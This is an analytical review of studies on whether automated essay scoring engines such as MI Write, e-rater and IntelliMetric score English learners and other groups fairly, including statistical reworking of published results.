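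All the writers in these two studies were learners, so the results cannot show whether either group of raters treats learners worse than it treats native speakers. But they show that a developer's choice of raters can matter, because an engine trained on the Persian speakers' scores would probably give grammar more weight. Training raters may not remove such differences. Plakans and Lee describe a study by Knoch (2011) in which feedback to individual raters did not reduce their bias.

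### How consistently raters score learners

Raters can be fair to learners on average and still score them less reliably than native speakers. Huang (2011), in *Generalizability Theory as Evidence of Concerns About Fairness*, examined writing scores from exams in two Canadian provinces. Generalizability theory splits the variation in scores into parts, such as real differences between students and disagreement between raters. For a single rater, a simple version is:

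reliability = variance between students / (variance between students + error variance)

In these exams, scores were less reliable for students writing in English as a second language than for native speakers. Plakans and Lee report that Huang (2012) also found less precise scores for second-language writers.

Scores may be less reliable for English learners than for native speakers even if raters are equally consistent with both groups. Suppose the error variance is 0.25 for both, but the variance between students is 0.75 for native speakers and 0.50 for learners, because the learners' abilities are more alike. Reliability is then 0.75 for native speakers and 0.67 for learners. The scores are worse at telling learners apart, but a learner is no more likely than a native speaker to get a score that is a point too low. If raters do disagree more about learners' essays, each learner is also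 more likely to get the wrong score.

Averaging two independent ratings halves the error variance in both cases, which raises the learners' reliability in the example from 0.67 to 0.80.

### Do language errors belong in the score?

Even when a penalty for grammar is measured perfectly, whether it is a bias depends on what the test is meant to assess. A student who writes "Ice melt because heat go in it" should lose points on a test of English grammar but not on a science test.

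Raters find it hard to judge ideas and language separately. Lindsey and Crusan describe a study by Russikoff in which raters who gave learners' essays a single overall score focused on language. When they rescored the essays separately for content and organization, they were surprised by how strong both were. The problem also arises in other university courses. O'Hagan (2015) studied essay marking in a discipline with many second-language students and found that assessors interpreted the criteria differently.

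Di Gennaro and Brewer (2025), in *Assessing approaches to writing assessment*, argue that teachers should define what each task assesses and tell students the criteria in advance. On this view, a penalty for grammar is fair if grammar is part of what the task assesses, and unfair if the teacher adds it later. They also say that grading mainly on spelling and surface grammar leaves out too much of what writing involves.

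Critics object that the criteria themselves can be unjust. Plakans and Lee ask whose variety of English a rubric treats as correct, and warn that automated scoring may mechanically repeat the inequities in rubrics and human judgments. If a rubric favors one community's English, more consistent scoring applies that preference more uniformly. Severino (1993) makes a related point about teaching in *The Sociopolitical Implications of Response to Second Language and Second Dialect Writing*, arguing that courses in academic English assume newcomers should quickly assimilate, even though the courses may look purely practical.

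Writing scholar Asao Inoue, who wrote *Antiracist writing assessment ecologies* (2015), distrusts any scale that depends on teachers' judgments of writing quality, and grades students on the labor they put in. In *Exploring Fairness and Seeking Social Justice*, Queen, Kirby and colleagues (2025) place Inoue's work within a broader movement to judge tests partly by the role they have played in discrimination.

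Di Gennaro and Brewer reply that hours of work do not measure writing ability, and that students have unequal amounts of free time. They agree that schools can overvalue standard English, but they see this as a question of justice for programs and policymakers, separate from whether a particular assessment is fair. They also point out that people can challenge explicit criteria more easily than hidden ones. Plakans and Lee do not accept that fairness and justice can be separated so cleanly, and they quote McNamara and Ryan's (2011) warning that concerns about fairness can obscure questions of justice.

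The argument against penalizing dialect applies less clearly to English learners. Johnson and VanBrackle put "errors" in quotation marks when they discuss African American English, because its features follow the rules of a dialect, but not when they discuss learners, whose errors they attribute to incomplete acquisition of English. Someone could oppose marking down a dialect form such as "hisself" and still think that a test of English should count missing articles as errors.

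Researchers can determine whether an engine adds bias without resolving the whole dispute over fair scoring. If a rubric penalizes missing articles such as "the", an engine that applies the intended penalty adds no bias of its own, even if the rubric is unjust.

### What an engine could inherit

These studies suggest several kinds of unfairness that an automated scoring engine could learn from human scores. However, they do not show that human raters are generally biased against English learners, and few of them involve schoolchildren.

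The simplest form of rater bias is a uniform penalty, like the 0.2 points that raters deducted from English learners' scores in the three-engine example. Only a comparison with an external criterion would reveal it.

A penalty tied to certain errors is harder to detect than a uniform one. Suppose raters wrongly lower the ideas score for missing articles, such as "the". If half the learners make no such errors and the other half lose 0.4 points each, the learners' average falls by 0.2, just as it would if every learner lost 0.2. Even with a good external criterion, the averages alone would not distinguish the two cases. If the raters also gave every learner an extra 0.2 points out of sympathy, the average would look fair, although half the learners would score 0.2 too high and half 0.2 too low.

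An engine might learn to penalize errors as human raters do without learning their leniency toward English learners. A rater who recognizes a learner's writing may forgive a missing article, but a simple feature-based engine gives each grammar error the same weight no matter who made it, so it could score learners lower than the raters did. Developers can test for this by repeating Johnson and VanBrackle's experiment on the engine, inserting or removing particular errors in thousands of essays to see how the scores change. They can also include error-free versions, which the original experiment left out.

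If raters score English learners' essays less reliably, auditors can detect this by comparing two raters' scores for the same essays, but not by comparing average scores. Most of the raters' random mistakes average out over a large training sample, so a scoring engine does not reproduce them. But if learners wrote only a small share of that sample and their scores are noisier, the sample contains less information about how to score their writing.

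## MI Write in elementary and middle schools

Wilson and Huang (2024), in *Validity of automated essay scores for elementary-age English language learners*, judged human and machine scores for the same children against two external criteria. They gave the clearest statement of the idea that scoring engines reproduce human bias.

The engine they tested belongs to MI Write, a program from the testing company Measurement Incorporated. A student types an essay and immediately gets a score from 1 to 5 on each of six traits, for a total of 6 to 30: idea development, organization, style, sentence fluency, word choice and conventions. Teachers use the program for practice and feedback, and some districts also use it to find students who need extra help.

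The University of Delaware, where Joshua Wilson teaches, describes a related study of nearly 3,500 students in grades 3 to 5. English learners' writing improved about as much over the school year as other students' writing did. But MI Write scored the essays, so equal gains are poor evidence that the scores are fair. If MI Write took half a point off every English learner's essay, the first and last scores would both be half a point lower, and the measured improvement would be the same.

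### Two outside tests for the same children

Wilson and Huang sampled 2,829 students in grades 3 to 5. They examined how well the MI Write score and the human score predicted results on two other writing tests, one designed for English learners and the other a state test for students in general.

They used multilevel regression, which predicts one score from another while allowing for the fact that students in the same class or school resemble each other. Ordinary regression treats 25 classmates as 25 independent pieces of evidence, which makes the results look more certain than they are. An extra term, called an interaction, lets the prediction line have a different slope for learners. In a simple version, the equation is:

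state score = a + b × (essay score) + c × (learner) + d × (essay score × learner) + class effect + error

"Learner" is 1 for English learners and 0 for everyone else. For other students, the c and d terms are zero, and each extra point on the essay predicts b more points on the state test. For learners, each extra point predicts b + d more. Statisticians call these two numbers simple slopes. If b is 12 and d is −5, an extra essay point predicts 12 more points on the state test for other students but only 7 for learners. A researcher can fit the equation once with human scores and once with machine scores, then compare the slopes.

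For English learners, the MI Write score predicted both tests about as well as the human score did. But the two scores were less closely related to the state test for English learners than for other students. Wilson and Huang concluded that MI Write was not uniquely biased, but that it "does reproduce the same biases evident with human scoring."

The comparison between machine and human scores is the stronger part of the study, because it checks both against the same imperfect criteria. If MI Write had scored English learners' essays erratically, its scores should have predicted the learners' test results less well than the human scores did.

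This comparison could still miss some kinds of added bias. If MI Write took a full point off every learner's essay, the learners would keep the same order and the same distances from each other, so only c would change, not the slope. An engine's consistency can also hide a weakness. Human scores vary partly by chance, which lowers their correlation with any other test. An engine gives the same essay the same score every time, so it could fail to measure part of what makes writing good and still predict test results as well as a human rater.

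Similar slopes do not show that MI Write reproduces a human bias. That would require evidence that the weaker relation between learners' essay scores and their state test results is a bias, and that the engine learned it from the raters. Human scores might predict learners' results poorly because raters dwell on grammar, and machine scores might do so because the engine relies on length. Or the essay scores might be fair, and learners' results on the state test might depend on things that no essay score could capture.

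### When the same score predicts different results

Psychologists use the term "differential prediction" when the same score predicts different results for different groups. *Evaluating validity and bias for hand-calculated and automated written expression curriculum-based measurement* (Matta, Mercer and Keller-Margulis, 2022) distinguishes two forms. Under intercept bias (c in the equation above), students with the same essay score do systematically better or worse on the later test depending on their group. Under slope bias (d), the essay score predicts the later test more accurately for one group than for another.

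The researchers tested for both forms of bias among 609 students in grades 2 to 5 at two suburban elementary schools. The students wrote a story for three minutes five times in one school year. The researchers used the average scores to predict students' results, up to five years later, on the writing test that Texas gave in fourth and seventh grade at the time.

Graduate students scored the stories by hand, using counts such as the number of words. The most complex count was the number of neighboring word pairs with correct spelling and grammar, minus the number of incorrect pairs. A free program called writeAlizer also scored the stories for overall quality. Scores from one version of writeAlizer correlated at 0.64 with the test taken in the same year, compared with 0.60 for the word-pair count and 0.38 for the simple word count. The program did as well as the best hand count and took much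 less work.

Matta and colleagues found no evidence of bias between Hispanic and African American students. Only one of their 84 tests of intercepts and slopes reached the usual threshold for significance, fewer than the four or so expected by chance. That test involved a measure counted by hand.

However, the study included too few white students to compare with the other two groups, so it could not detect a bias that affected Hispanic and African American students equally. It also did not compare English learners with other students, although they made up 30% of the third graders. Most of them may well have been Hispanic, but a result for all Hispanic students could easily hide a problem for the English learners among them.

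### Predicting who will fall short on the state test

Zhang and Wilson (2025), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Automated Writing Evaluation in Predicting English Language Arts*, compared English learners with other students at eight middle schools in a mid-Atlantic district. Of the 3,307 students, 466 were English learners. The students wrote argumentative essays in the fall, winter and spring of the 2023–24 school year, and MI Write scored them. The researchers tested how well the scores predicted which students would fall below "proficient" that spring on the state's English language arts test, Smarter Balanced.

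Their main measure was the area under the curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen student who reached proficiency had a higher essay score than a randomly chosen student who did not, counting a tie as half. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect predictor would give 1.

For students who were not English learners, the area was between 0.78 and 0.79 in all three seasons. For English learners, it was 0.73 in the fall, 0.68 in the winter and 0.70 in the spring. Zhang and Wilson set 0.70 as the minimum for acceptable accuracy.

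The figures for English learners are imprecise because only 28 of them, about 6%, were proficient. Apparently just four of those were in sixth grade, since the share whom MI Write classified correctly there changes only in steps of a quarter. For learners in all grades together, the 95% confidence interval for the winter figure runs from 0.57 to 0.79. Chance could account for much of the difference between learners and other students, since the winter gap is about twice its standard error and the gaps in fall and spring are smaller than that.

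The low rate of proficiency would also make it hard for a school to use the scores to predict which learners would become proficient. Using the fall essay scores and the cutoff that best balanced the two kinds of mistake, a school would have flagged 70% of the learners who later fell short and cleared 68% of those who reached proficiency. Yet only 13% of the learners it cleared would have reached proficiency. Overall, its predictions would have been right for about 70% of learners, compared with 94% if it had simply flagged everyone. This does not mean that MI Write scored the essays unfairly, because even a fairly good test has trouble identifying the proficient learners when nearly everyone falls short.

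Zhang and Wilson recommend that schools follow up with human-scored writing tests when MI Write flags a learner. They cite Chen, Hebert and Wilson (2022), who found that elementary students' scores were less reliable for struggling writers and also recommended follow-up human scoring. But Zhang and Wilson had no human scores for their middle schoolers, so they could not show that human raters would have predicted any better. Wilson and Huang found that human scores in the elementary grades had the same weakness as MI Write's. A second essay might still help by providing more evidence about the student, whether a person or a machine scores it.

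Some evidence suggests that the weaker prediction for learners does not depend on either engines or raters' judgments of quality. Zhang and Wilson describe a study by Keller-Margulis and colleagues (2016) that used measures based on counts, such as the percentage of correct word pairs, to predict fourth graders' results on the Texas writing test. The predictions were more accurate for native speakers than for learners, but the sample contained only about 19 learners, so the result is weak evidence on its own. If it holds, unfair judgments by raters can't fully explain the difference.

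### A narrow range of scores weakens a correlation

A simpler explanation is that English learners' scores on the state test are more alike. Random errors of a few points in essay scores rarely change the ranking much in a group with both very weak and very strong writers, but they change it a lot when the writers are similar. This lowers the correlation, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

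Zhang and Wilson mention range restriction as a limitation but do not correct for it. Their tables contain the numbers needed for a standard correction. In sixth grade, state test scores had a standard deviation of 103.8 for other students but only 67.9 for learners. The correction estimates what the learners' correlation would be if their state scores were as spread out as the other students':

corrected correlation = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

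Here r is the English learners' observed correlation, and u is the other students' standard deviation divided by the learners'. For the fall essay in sixth grade, r is 0.392 and u is 103.8/67.9, or 1.53. The numerator is 0.60 and the denominator is 1.10, so the learners' corrected correlation is about 0.55, compared with 0.60 for the other students.

The table gives the results for all three grades. Zhang and Wilson reported the correlations in the second and last columns. The corrected figures, which they did not report, come from applying the formula to their published numbers.

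| Grade and season | Learners, reported | Learners, corrected | Other students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, fall | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 6, winter | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| 6, spring | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 7, fall | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| 7, winter | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| 7, spring | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| 8, fall | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 8, winter | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| 8, spring | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

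On average, the correction reduces the difference between English learners and other students from 0.19 to 0.07. Most of what looks like weaker prediction for learners would therefore appear with any fair but imperfect score. Seventh grade in winter is an exception, where the difference is still 0.25 after the correction.

The correction assumes that MI Write scores rise with state test scores along a straight line, that the line is equally steep for English learners and other students, and that essay scores scatter equally widely around it. It also treats English learners as if schools had classified them by their state test scores, when schools mainly use a different English test.

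The same tables allow a rough check of these assumptions. MI Write's scores were not noticeably more erratic for learners than for their classmates. In the fall, essay scores were typically 4.2 points from the line for learners and 4.0 for their classmates in sixth grade, 3.1 and 3.8 in seventh, and 3.6 and 3.9 in eighth. The line was less steep for learners, though. A difference of 100 points on the state test went with a difference of 2.6 essay points for learners and 2.9 for their classmates in sixth grade, 1.8 and 2.7 in seventh, and 2.1 and 2.3 in eighth. Random error in the state test probably explains part of this, because the error makes up a larger share of the differences between students when their scores are close together.

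Wilson and Huang's younger students came from a different sample, so we cannot use these numbers to correct their results. But if the learners' scores in that sample also had a narrow range, both human and machine scores would have correlated less with the state test, even if the raters had no bias for the engine to reproduce. The study did find lower correlations for both. A narrow range of essay scores affects a regression slope less than a correlation, but a narrow range of state test scores still flattens the slope.

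### Matching on one test or the other

Correlations do not show whether MI Write's scores for English learners are too low. Testing that requires comparing English learners with other students who have the same result on one of the two scores, and the answer depends on which score is used. Zhang and Wilson did not publish this comparison, but it can be calculated from the averages, standard deviations and correlations they reported.

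English learners in sixth grade with a fall MI Write score of 14 had a predicted state test score of about 2,416, roughly 75 points below the 2,492 predicted for other students with the same MI Write score. By the usual standard for intercept bias, MI Write scored English learners' essays too high, because a single prediction line for all students would overestimate their state test scores.

Among students with a state test score of 2,500, English learners had expected MI Write scores of 15.2 in sixth grade, 12.3 in seventh and 14.0 in eighth, compared with 15.7, 13.4 and 15.2 for other students. By this comparison, MI Write was too harsh on English learners by about half a point in sixth grade and a little over a point in seventh and eighth.

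Both results can be correct because of regression toward the mean, which also distorts matching on a human score. English learners average lower on both tests, so when students are matched on either score, the learners will tend to score lower on the other than the students they are matched with.

Matching on the state test is probably less misleading, since that test is much longer than a single essay and chance affects its scores less. But even a shortfall of one point on a 24-point range would not establish bias, because the learners might really be weaker at writing than classmates with the same combined result in reading and writing. The study has no human scores of the essays to show whether raters gave learners the same shortfall, so it can't distinguish reproduced bias from added bias, or either from a real difference in writing.

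### The state test's own faults

The Smarter Balanced test is an imperfect criterion for writing because it also measures reading and includes multiple-choice questions alongside short and long writing tasks. The district's MI Write tasks required no reading of source texts, because Zhang and Wilson did not want students' reading ability to affect their writing scores. This was sensible for measuring writing, but it made the tasks less like the state test. A recently arrived learner might write a simple, well-organized essay about something she knows and then struggle with a long passage on the state test. Her essay score would then be a poor predictor of her test result, even if it measured her writing accurately.

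A state test can also share a scoring engine's bias. Machines score most Smarter Balanced questions and may score some of the writing tasks too. If the state's engine and MI Write both reward length, their scores will agree partly for that reason, and MI Write will look more accurate than a human rater who ignores length. If both engines penalize English learners for the same harmless errors, the penalty will look justified when MI Write is judged against the state test.

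State test scores also contain random error. The test places about 81% or 82% of middle school students in the correct one of its four performance levels, according to figures that Zhang and Wilson cite. The essays did not count for anything, so some capable students may not have tried very hard. About a third of the spring essay scores were missing, and the researchers replaced each one with the average of the student's other MI Write scores. This kept every student in the study, but it made the scores from the three seasons less independent than they look.

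Wilson and Huang's study also used a writing test designed for English learners, whose tasks should suit these students better than those on a general state test. MI Write and human scores predicted learners' results on this test about equally well too, which makes it less likely that faults in the general test alone produced the match between human and machine scores. But other students do not normally take the learners' test, so it can't show whether essay scores predict results less well for learners than for everyone else.

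### The engine and its raters on the same essays

In a later study, *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, Huang and Wilson (2025) compared human raters, essay by essay, with PEG (Project Essay Grade), the engine that produces MI Write's scores. They used 541 essays that third and fourth graders had written about national parks or crabs after reading short texts. About 40% of the students were English learners. PEG's current version combines more than 800 text features with deep learning. Professional raters at Measurement Incorporated, where Huang works, provided the human scores.

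PEG agreed with the raters less on learners' essays, with a kappa of 0.69 for learners and 0.80 for other students. This gap alone would not show that PEG made larger errors on learners' essays, because a narrow range of scores lowers kappa just as it lowers a correlation. But Huang and Wilson also compared the squared differences between machine and human scores, which a narrow range does not by itself change. The average squared difference was 6.3 larger for learners. If the typical error was 3 points for other students, for example, it would be 3.9 for learners.

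The raters may have been less consistent on English learners' essays too, which would make any scoring engine look less accurate on those essays. A second rater scored only 57 of the essays. The squared differences between the two raters' scores were about 1.0 larger for English learners. This gap was not statistically significant, but the sample is too small to rule out a substantial difference.

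Huang and Wilson describe one of their measures as the absolute difference between machine and human scores, but their results suggest that it is the signed difference, which would show whether PEG scored learners too high or too low. If the measure were absolute, the result would mean that PEG's errors were 0.69 points larger for learners, in either direction. However, the results for the six traits, from 0.090 for conventions to 0.133 for idea development, add up to exactly the 0.693 reported for the total score, and the second rater's results also add up exactly. Signed differences must add up this way, but absolute differences generally do not, because an error of +1 on one trait and an error of −1 on another cancel out in the total.

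The researchers therefore probably used the signed difference, the machine score minus the human score. If so, that difference was about 0.7 points higher for English learners than for other students, a small advantage for learners on a 24-point range. Without an external criterion, nobody can tell whether PEG corrected harsh human ratings or introduced a new error.

Once Huang and Wilson controlled for the human score, learner status had no significant effect on PEG's errors for the total score or for any trait. One likely explanation is that PEG pulls extreme scores toward the middle no matter who wrote the essay. This would raise the average for a group with many low scores and lower the scores of the best writers in every group, including English learners.

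Huang, Palermo and Wilson (2026) later compared a feature-based engine, human raters and a chatbot model on a larger sample of 1,768 essays from the same two grades. In the abstract, on Measurement Incorporated's *Research & Expertise* page, they report that every scoring model showed some differences between groups of students.

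## E-rater and IntelliMetric on admission and English tests

The MI Write studies treated English learners as one group. ETS, which runs the TOEFL English test and the GRE graduate admission test, could divide its much larger samples by first language or country. Its older studies of e-rater, its feature-based scoring engine, found that the same engine can score some second-language writers lower than human raters do and others much higher.

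### Five groups of writers in 1999

*Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers* (Burstein and Chodorow, 1999) tested an early e-rater on 1,138 essays from the Test of Written English, which human raters scored from 1 to 6. For each of two essay questions, a regression selected seven or eight of about 52 features. Typical e-rater features at the time were counts of words such as "would" and "might," counts of terms such as "for example" that develop an argument, and how closely the vocabulary resembled that of high-scoring essays.

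The table combines the two questions, using the averages Burstein and Chodorow published for each. The last column is the e-rater average minus the human average, calculated before rounding.

| First language | Essays | Human average | E-rater average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 297 | 3.84 | 3.69 | −0.15 |
| Chinese | 292 | 4.01 | 4.08 | +0.07 |
| Spanish | 269 | 4.02 | 3.69 | −0.32 |
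| English, born in the US | 200 | 4.89 | 4.94 | +0.05 |
| English, born elsewhere | 80 | 4.52 | 4.56 | +0.04 |

The human raters gave Chinese and Spanish speakers almost the same average score, but e-rater scored the Spanish speakers 0.39 points lower than the Chinese speakers. Regression toward the mean can't explain this, because it would shift the scores of two groups with the same human average by about the same amount. The gap between Spanish speakers and US-born English speakers grew from 0.88 points in the human scores to 1.25 in e-rater's.

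Burstein and Chodorow considered the differences small, since each was a fraction of a point. They also found no significant difference between language groups in how often e-rater came within one point of the human score. But that standard is very lenient, since a program that gave every essay a 4 would have met it for 84% of the essays, compared with about 92% for e-rater.

Non-native speakers wrote about three-quarters of the training essays. A shortage of learners' writing, which the 2025 Texas bill tried to address, therefore does not explain why e-rater scored Spanish speakers so low.

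The researchers did not work out which features were responsible. They had left out direct measures of length because the scoring guide did not mention it, but many of their features were counts, which tend to rise as an essay gets longer. *An Annotated Bibliography of Writing Assessment* (Haswell, Donnelly and colleagues, 2012) describes a later study of TOEFL essays by Chodorow and Burstein (2004), in which a newer e-rater relied less on length. Once Chodorow and Burstein took length out, however, e-rater's other features explained only 14% of the variation in human scores.

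### Mainland China on the GRE and the TOEFL

*Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2012) compared e-rater with human raters on both tests. At the time, GRE test takers wrote two essays, one taking a position on an issue and the other criticizing a short argument.

*The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) summarizes the GRE half of the study. It reports a sample of about 3,000 essays for each essay type, but the figure is probably for each question, because a related evaluation, also of 252 questions, used more than 750,000 essays.

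On the GRE issue essay, test takers from mainland China averaged 3.29 from human raters and 3.74 from e-rater, a difference of 0.45 points on a six-point scale. E-rater also gave them a higher average than human raters did on the argument essay, but by a smaller margin. The two averages were nearly equal for most other countries, and the difference was much smaller for Taiwan, where people also speak Mandarin, than for the mainland. Among US groups, the clearest exception was African American test takers, whose average on the argument essay was lower from e-rater than from human raters, at about 3.1 compared with 3.3.

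TOEFL Resources' *A Few More E-Rater Notes*, a blog post by a teacher of the test, reports that e-rater again favored writers from mainland China on the TOEFL, but by only 0.25 standard deviations. It favored Korean writers less, and gave Arabic and Hindi speakers lower scores than human raters did. The result for Arabic speakers matches the one from 1999.

The comparable figure for China on the GRE issue essay was 0.60 standard deviations, or 0.45 points. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, a critique of automated scoring, incorrectly describes it as more than half a point.

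The differences were "generally not large" but "substantial enough that they should not be ignored," according to the 2012 article, as quoted by Haswell and colleagues. They also depended on the engine, since researchers who later tested a language model on TOEFL essays found the opposite pattern for East Asian writers.

### Long essays with many errors

In *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, Ramineni and Williamson (2018) used statistical methods and human review to find out why e-rater's scores differed from the human raters' scores. An earlier account of this research, in Wendler and Bridgeman, gives the main figures. The researchers took GRE essays from July 2009 to February 2010, 1,000 for each of 101 issue questions and 114 argument questions, and built new e-rater models from single human scores.

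The table shows their results for the issue essay. The first five rows are the countries where people took the test, and the last four are ethnic groups. A positive difference means that e-rater scored the group higher than human raters did.

| Group | Essays | Human average | E-rater average | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 | +0.68 |
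| India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 | +0.09 |
| Japan | 303 | 3.18 | 3.16 | −0.02 |
| Korea | 1,008 | 2.81 | 2.84 | +0.02 |
| Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.06 |
| White | 56,058 | 4.00 | 3.97 | −0.04 |
| African American | 6,263 | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.09 |
| Hispanic | 5,401 | 3.72 | 3.68 | −0.05 |
| Asian | 8,746 | 3.50 | 3.59 | +0.09 |

China's difference is 0.45 points again. It looks larger than before in standard deviations because the Chinese test takers' scores were bunched closely together.

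Something about the Chinese essays in particular must have raised their e-rater scores. Human raters scored them well below most American essays, so an engine that pulls low scores toward the middle would raise China's average. But it would also raise the averages for India, Korea and Taiwan, which human raters scored about as low or lower, and e-rater barely changed those.

The researchers next compared the essays feature by feature. On the issue task, test takers in China made more errors in grammar, usage and mechanics than test takers as a whole, which lowered their e-rater scores. But they also wrote longer essays, used more sophisticated words and scored higher on organization, all of which raised their scores. E-rater measured organization by counting parts of the essay, such as an introduction or a supporting point.

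Finally, the researchers had five expert raters rescore and comment on essays on which e-rater and the original rater disagreed most. The sample included 90 issue essays by test takers from China, and 313 argument essays by African American test takers and test takers from China and Taiwan. The researchers concluded from this review that e-rater penalized language errors too lightly, gave too much credit for length, and occasionally gave too little for content. The most extreme disagreements may have different causes from the average difference, but these conclusions fit the comparison of features.

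The review also suggested that human raters and e-rater combine an essay's strengths and weaknesses in different ways. E-rater adds them up with fixed weights, while the raters seemed to follow conditional rules, in which one quality of an essay can limit how much the others count.

Suppose an engine uses this equation, with made-up weights:

score = 2 + 0.5 × (length in hundreds of words) − 0.25 × (errors per 100 words)

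An essay of 300 words with 2 errors per 100 words gets 2 + 1.5 − 0.5, or 3. An essay of 500 words with 6 errors per 100 words gets 2 + 2.5 − 1.5, also 3, because the extra 200 words make up for the extra errors. A rater might instead follow the rule that an essay can't get more than 2 if its errors often obscure the meaning. Under that rule, the second essay gets a 2 no matter how long it is.

An engine with fixed weights can still match the raters very well on average. If most people who write long essays also make few errors, the rule seldom matters, and the regression will produce weights that work for them. The weights fail for a group that writes long essays with many errors, as the test takers in China did.

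### Memorized passages

The length and the sophisticated words may have come partly from memorized text. In a passage that Perelman quotes, the 2012 article suggests that coaching schools in mainland China teach students to memorize large chunks of text and reproduce them on the test. A human rater who notices that a passage is slightly off topic may lower the score. E-rater could detect an essay that had nothing to do with the question, but not a well-written paragraph that only loosely fitted it.

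The teacher behind TOEFL Resources explains how this works. A student memorizes a sentence with a gap for the topic, such as "To begin with, ____ can improve our overall physical condition," and a general statement about health to follow it. Five or six such sentences on different themes cover most questions, and 15% or 20% of the essay will be in perfect English. ETS researchers have studied this strategy as "shell language," including in *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy* (Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues, 2013).

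Memorization explains the contrast between mainland China and Taiwan, which would be puzzling if Mandarin itself were the cause. It also fits the smaller difference on the argument essay, where a memorized general passage is harder to use because the writer has to criticize a particular argument. Both human and e-rater scores varied less in mainland China than in Korea or Taiwan, which could be because many students had learned similar passages or because they were similar in ability.

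But this evidence is indirect. Wendler and Bridgeman present memorization as one possible explanation, and they give no figure for how much of the Chinese essays was memorized. They add that ETS developed software to detect text that closely resembles another test taker's.

Perelman offers another explanation, that e-rater overlooks errors typical of Mandarin speakers. He cites studies in which Criterion, the classroom version of e-rater, caught only about 40% of article errors and 25% of preposition errors. Missed errors could well have contributed, since the expert review also found e-rater too lenient about language. But they can't be the whole explanation, because Mandarin speakers in Taiwan should have benefited just as much, and so should Japanese and Korean speakers, whose languages also lack articles.

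Perelman's own experiment supports the point about length. He and three students wrote a program that generates meaningless essays full of rare words, and he submitted 38 of them to an ETS practice site for the GRE. E-rater gave 16 of them the top score of 6, and 14 of those were between 950 and 999 words long. No human read the essays, so the experiment shows how e-rater alone would score them, not how they would score on the real test.

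### Were the raters right?

If test takers memorized the passages, the raters were right to give them little credit. The GRE essay is meant to test how well someone reasons about a question they have just read, and a memorized paragraph gives no evidence of that. The expert review also supports the raters, although experts who use the same scoring guide may share the original raters' bias.

ETS told test takers that scoring emphasized critical thinking and analytical writing over grammar and mechanics, according to Perelman, as quoted by TOEFL Resources. If human raters still gave well-reasoned essays low scores because of their grammar, some Chinese test takers deserved higher scores than the raters gave them. But e-rater would have been right to score them higher only by accident, because it gave the extra points for length, vocabulary and the number of parts in an essay, and did not measure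 the quality of the reasoning.

An external measure could help settle the matter. Wendler and Bridgeman report that e-rater scores generally correlated more closely than human scores with other measures, such as GRE verbal scores and undergraduate grades. But this result combines all test takers, and it may partly reflect random error in the human scores. Researchers would need to check whether Chinese students who received higher scores from e-rater than from human raters later wrote better in graduate school than their human scores predicted.

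Ramineni and Williamson leave open whether e-rater, the human scoring or both were at fault. For test takers from mainland China, the evidence points mostly to e-rater. The evidence against e-rater is much weaker for the Spanish and Arabic speakers in the 1999 study, because nobody examined why it scored them lower.

### IntelliMetric and matched groups on the GMAT

The GMAT, a business school admission test, began using e-rater in 1999 and later switched to IntelliMetric, an engine from Vantage Learning. A British test taker then wrote to ask whether the engine penalized people who did not write in American English. *Fairness of Automated Essay Scoring of GMAT® AWA* (Guo, 2009) investigated this question and also compared non-native with native speakers, women with men, and Asian, African and Latino Americans with white Americans.

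Test takers wrote two essays, and one human rater and IntelliMetric each scored both from 0 to 6. Guo began with 104,332 people who took the test between March and December 2006 and randomly selected 300 non-native speakers. For each, he looked for a native speaker similar on ten variables: the human essay score, verbal and quantitative test scores, undergraduate grades, highest level of education, undergraduate major, intended degree, years of work experience, gender and age.

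It is nearly impossible to find two people who match on all ten variables, so Guo used propensity score matching. This method uses a regression to reduce the variables to one number, the estimated probability that someone is a non-native speaker. Guo then paired each non-native speaker with the native speaker whose estimated probability was closest. Paired people may differ on any one variable, but the two groups should be similar on average.

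IntelliMetric gave the non-native speakers an average of 4.39 and the matched native speakers 4.37. Neither this difference nor any in the other five comparisons was statistically significant. Native speakers of other kinds of English averaged 5.23 and the matched Americans 5.19, so the British test taker's worry was also unfounded, at least on average. Guo concluded that the engine was fair to all the groups.

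Guo aimed to rule out a difference of 0.2 points or more, and the samples were large enough to do so. A calculation from the published significance test suggests that the true difference between non-native and native speakers lies between 0.09 points against the non-native speakers and 0.13 points in their favor. The audit limit of 0.10 standard deviations would be about 0.08 points here, so the study can't quite rule out a difference that large.

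The matching was also slightly uneven. Human raters had given the non-native speakers 4.34 on average and the native speakers 4.25. IntelliMetric scored the non-native speakers 0.05 higher than the raters did and the native speakers 0.12 higher, so the non-native speakers gained 0.07 points less. A difference this small could easily be chance. Regression toward the mean would also produce a difference in this direction, because the non-native speakers had the higher human scores.

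A more serious problem is that Guo excluded every test taker with an essay on which the human and IntelliMetric scores differed by more than one point. He reasoned that a further human rating had reduced or removed IntelliMetric's influence on the final scores for these essays. But the study compared IntelliMetric's own scores rather than the final scores, and these were the essays on which it disagreed most with the human raters. If IntelliMetric had scored some non-native speakers far too low, the exclusion would have removed many of them from the analysis.

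Guo assumed that the human scores were unbiased, so the study could not detect any bias that IntelliMetric had learned from the raters. The study also put non-native speakers of every first language in one group, so an engine that overscored Chinese speakers and underscored Spanish speakers, as e-rater did in 1999, could look fair if the errors canceled out.

### Using the machine only as a check

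When ETS found the differences on the GRE, it decided not to count e-rater's scores toward the results. Under the arrangement Wendler and Bridgeman describe, a human rater scored each essay first, then e-rater scored it. If the two scores were within half a point, the test taker received the human score. If they were further apart, a second human scored the essay, and the test taker received the average of the two human scores. ETS chose half a point as the limit because at that limit no group showed a difference large enough to flag.

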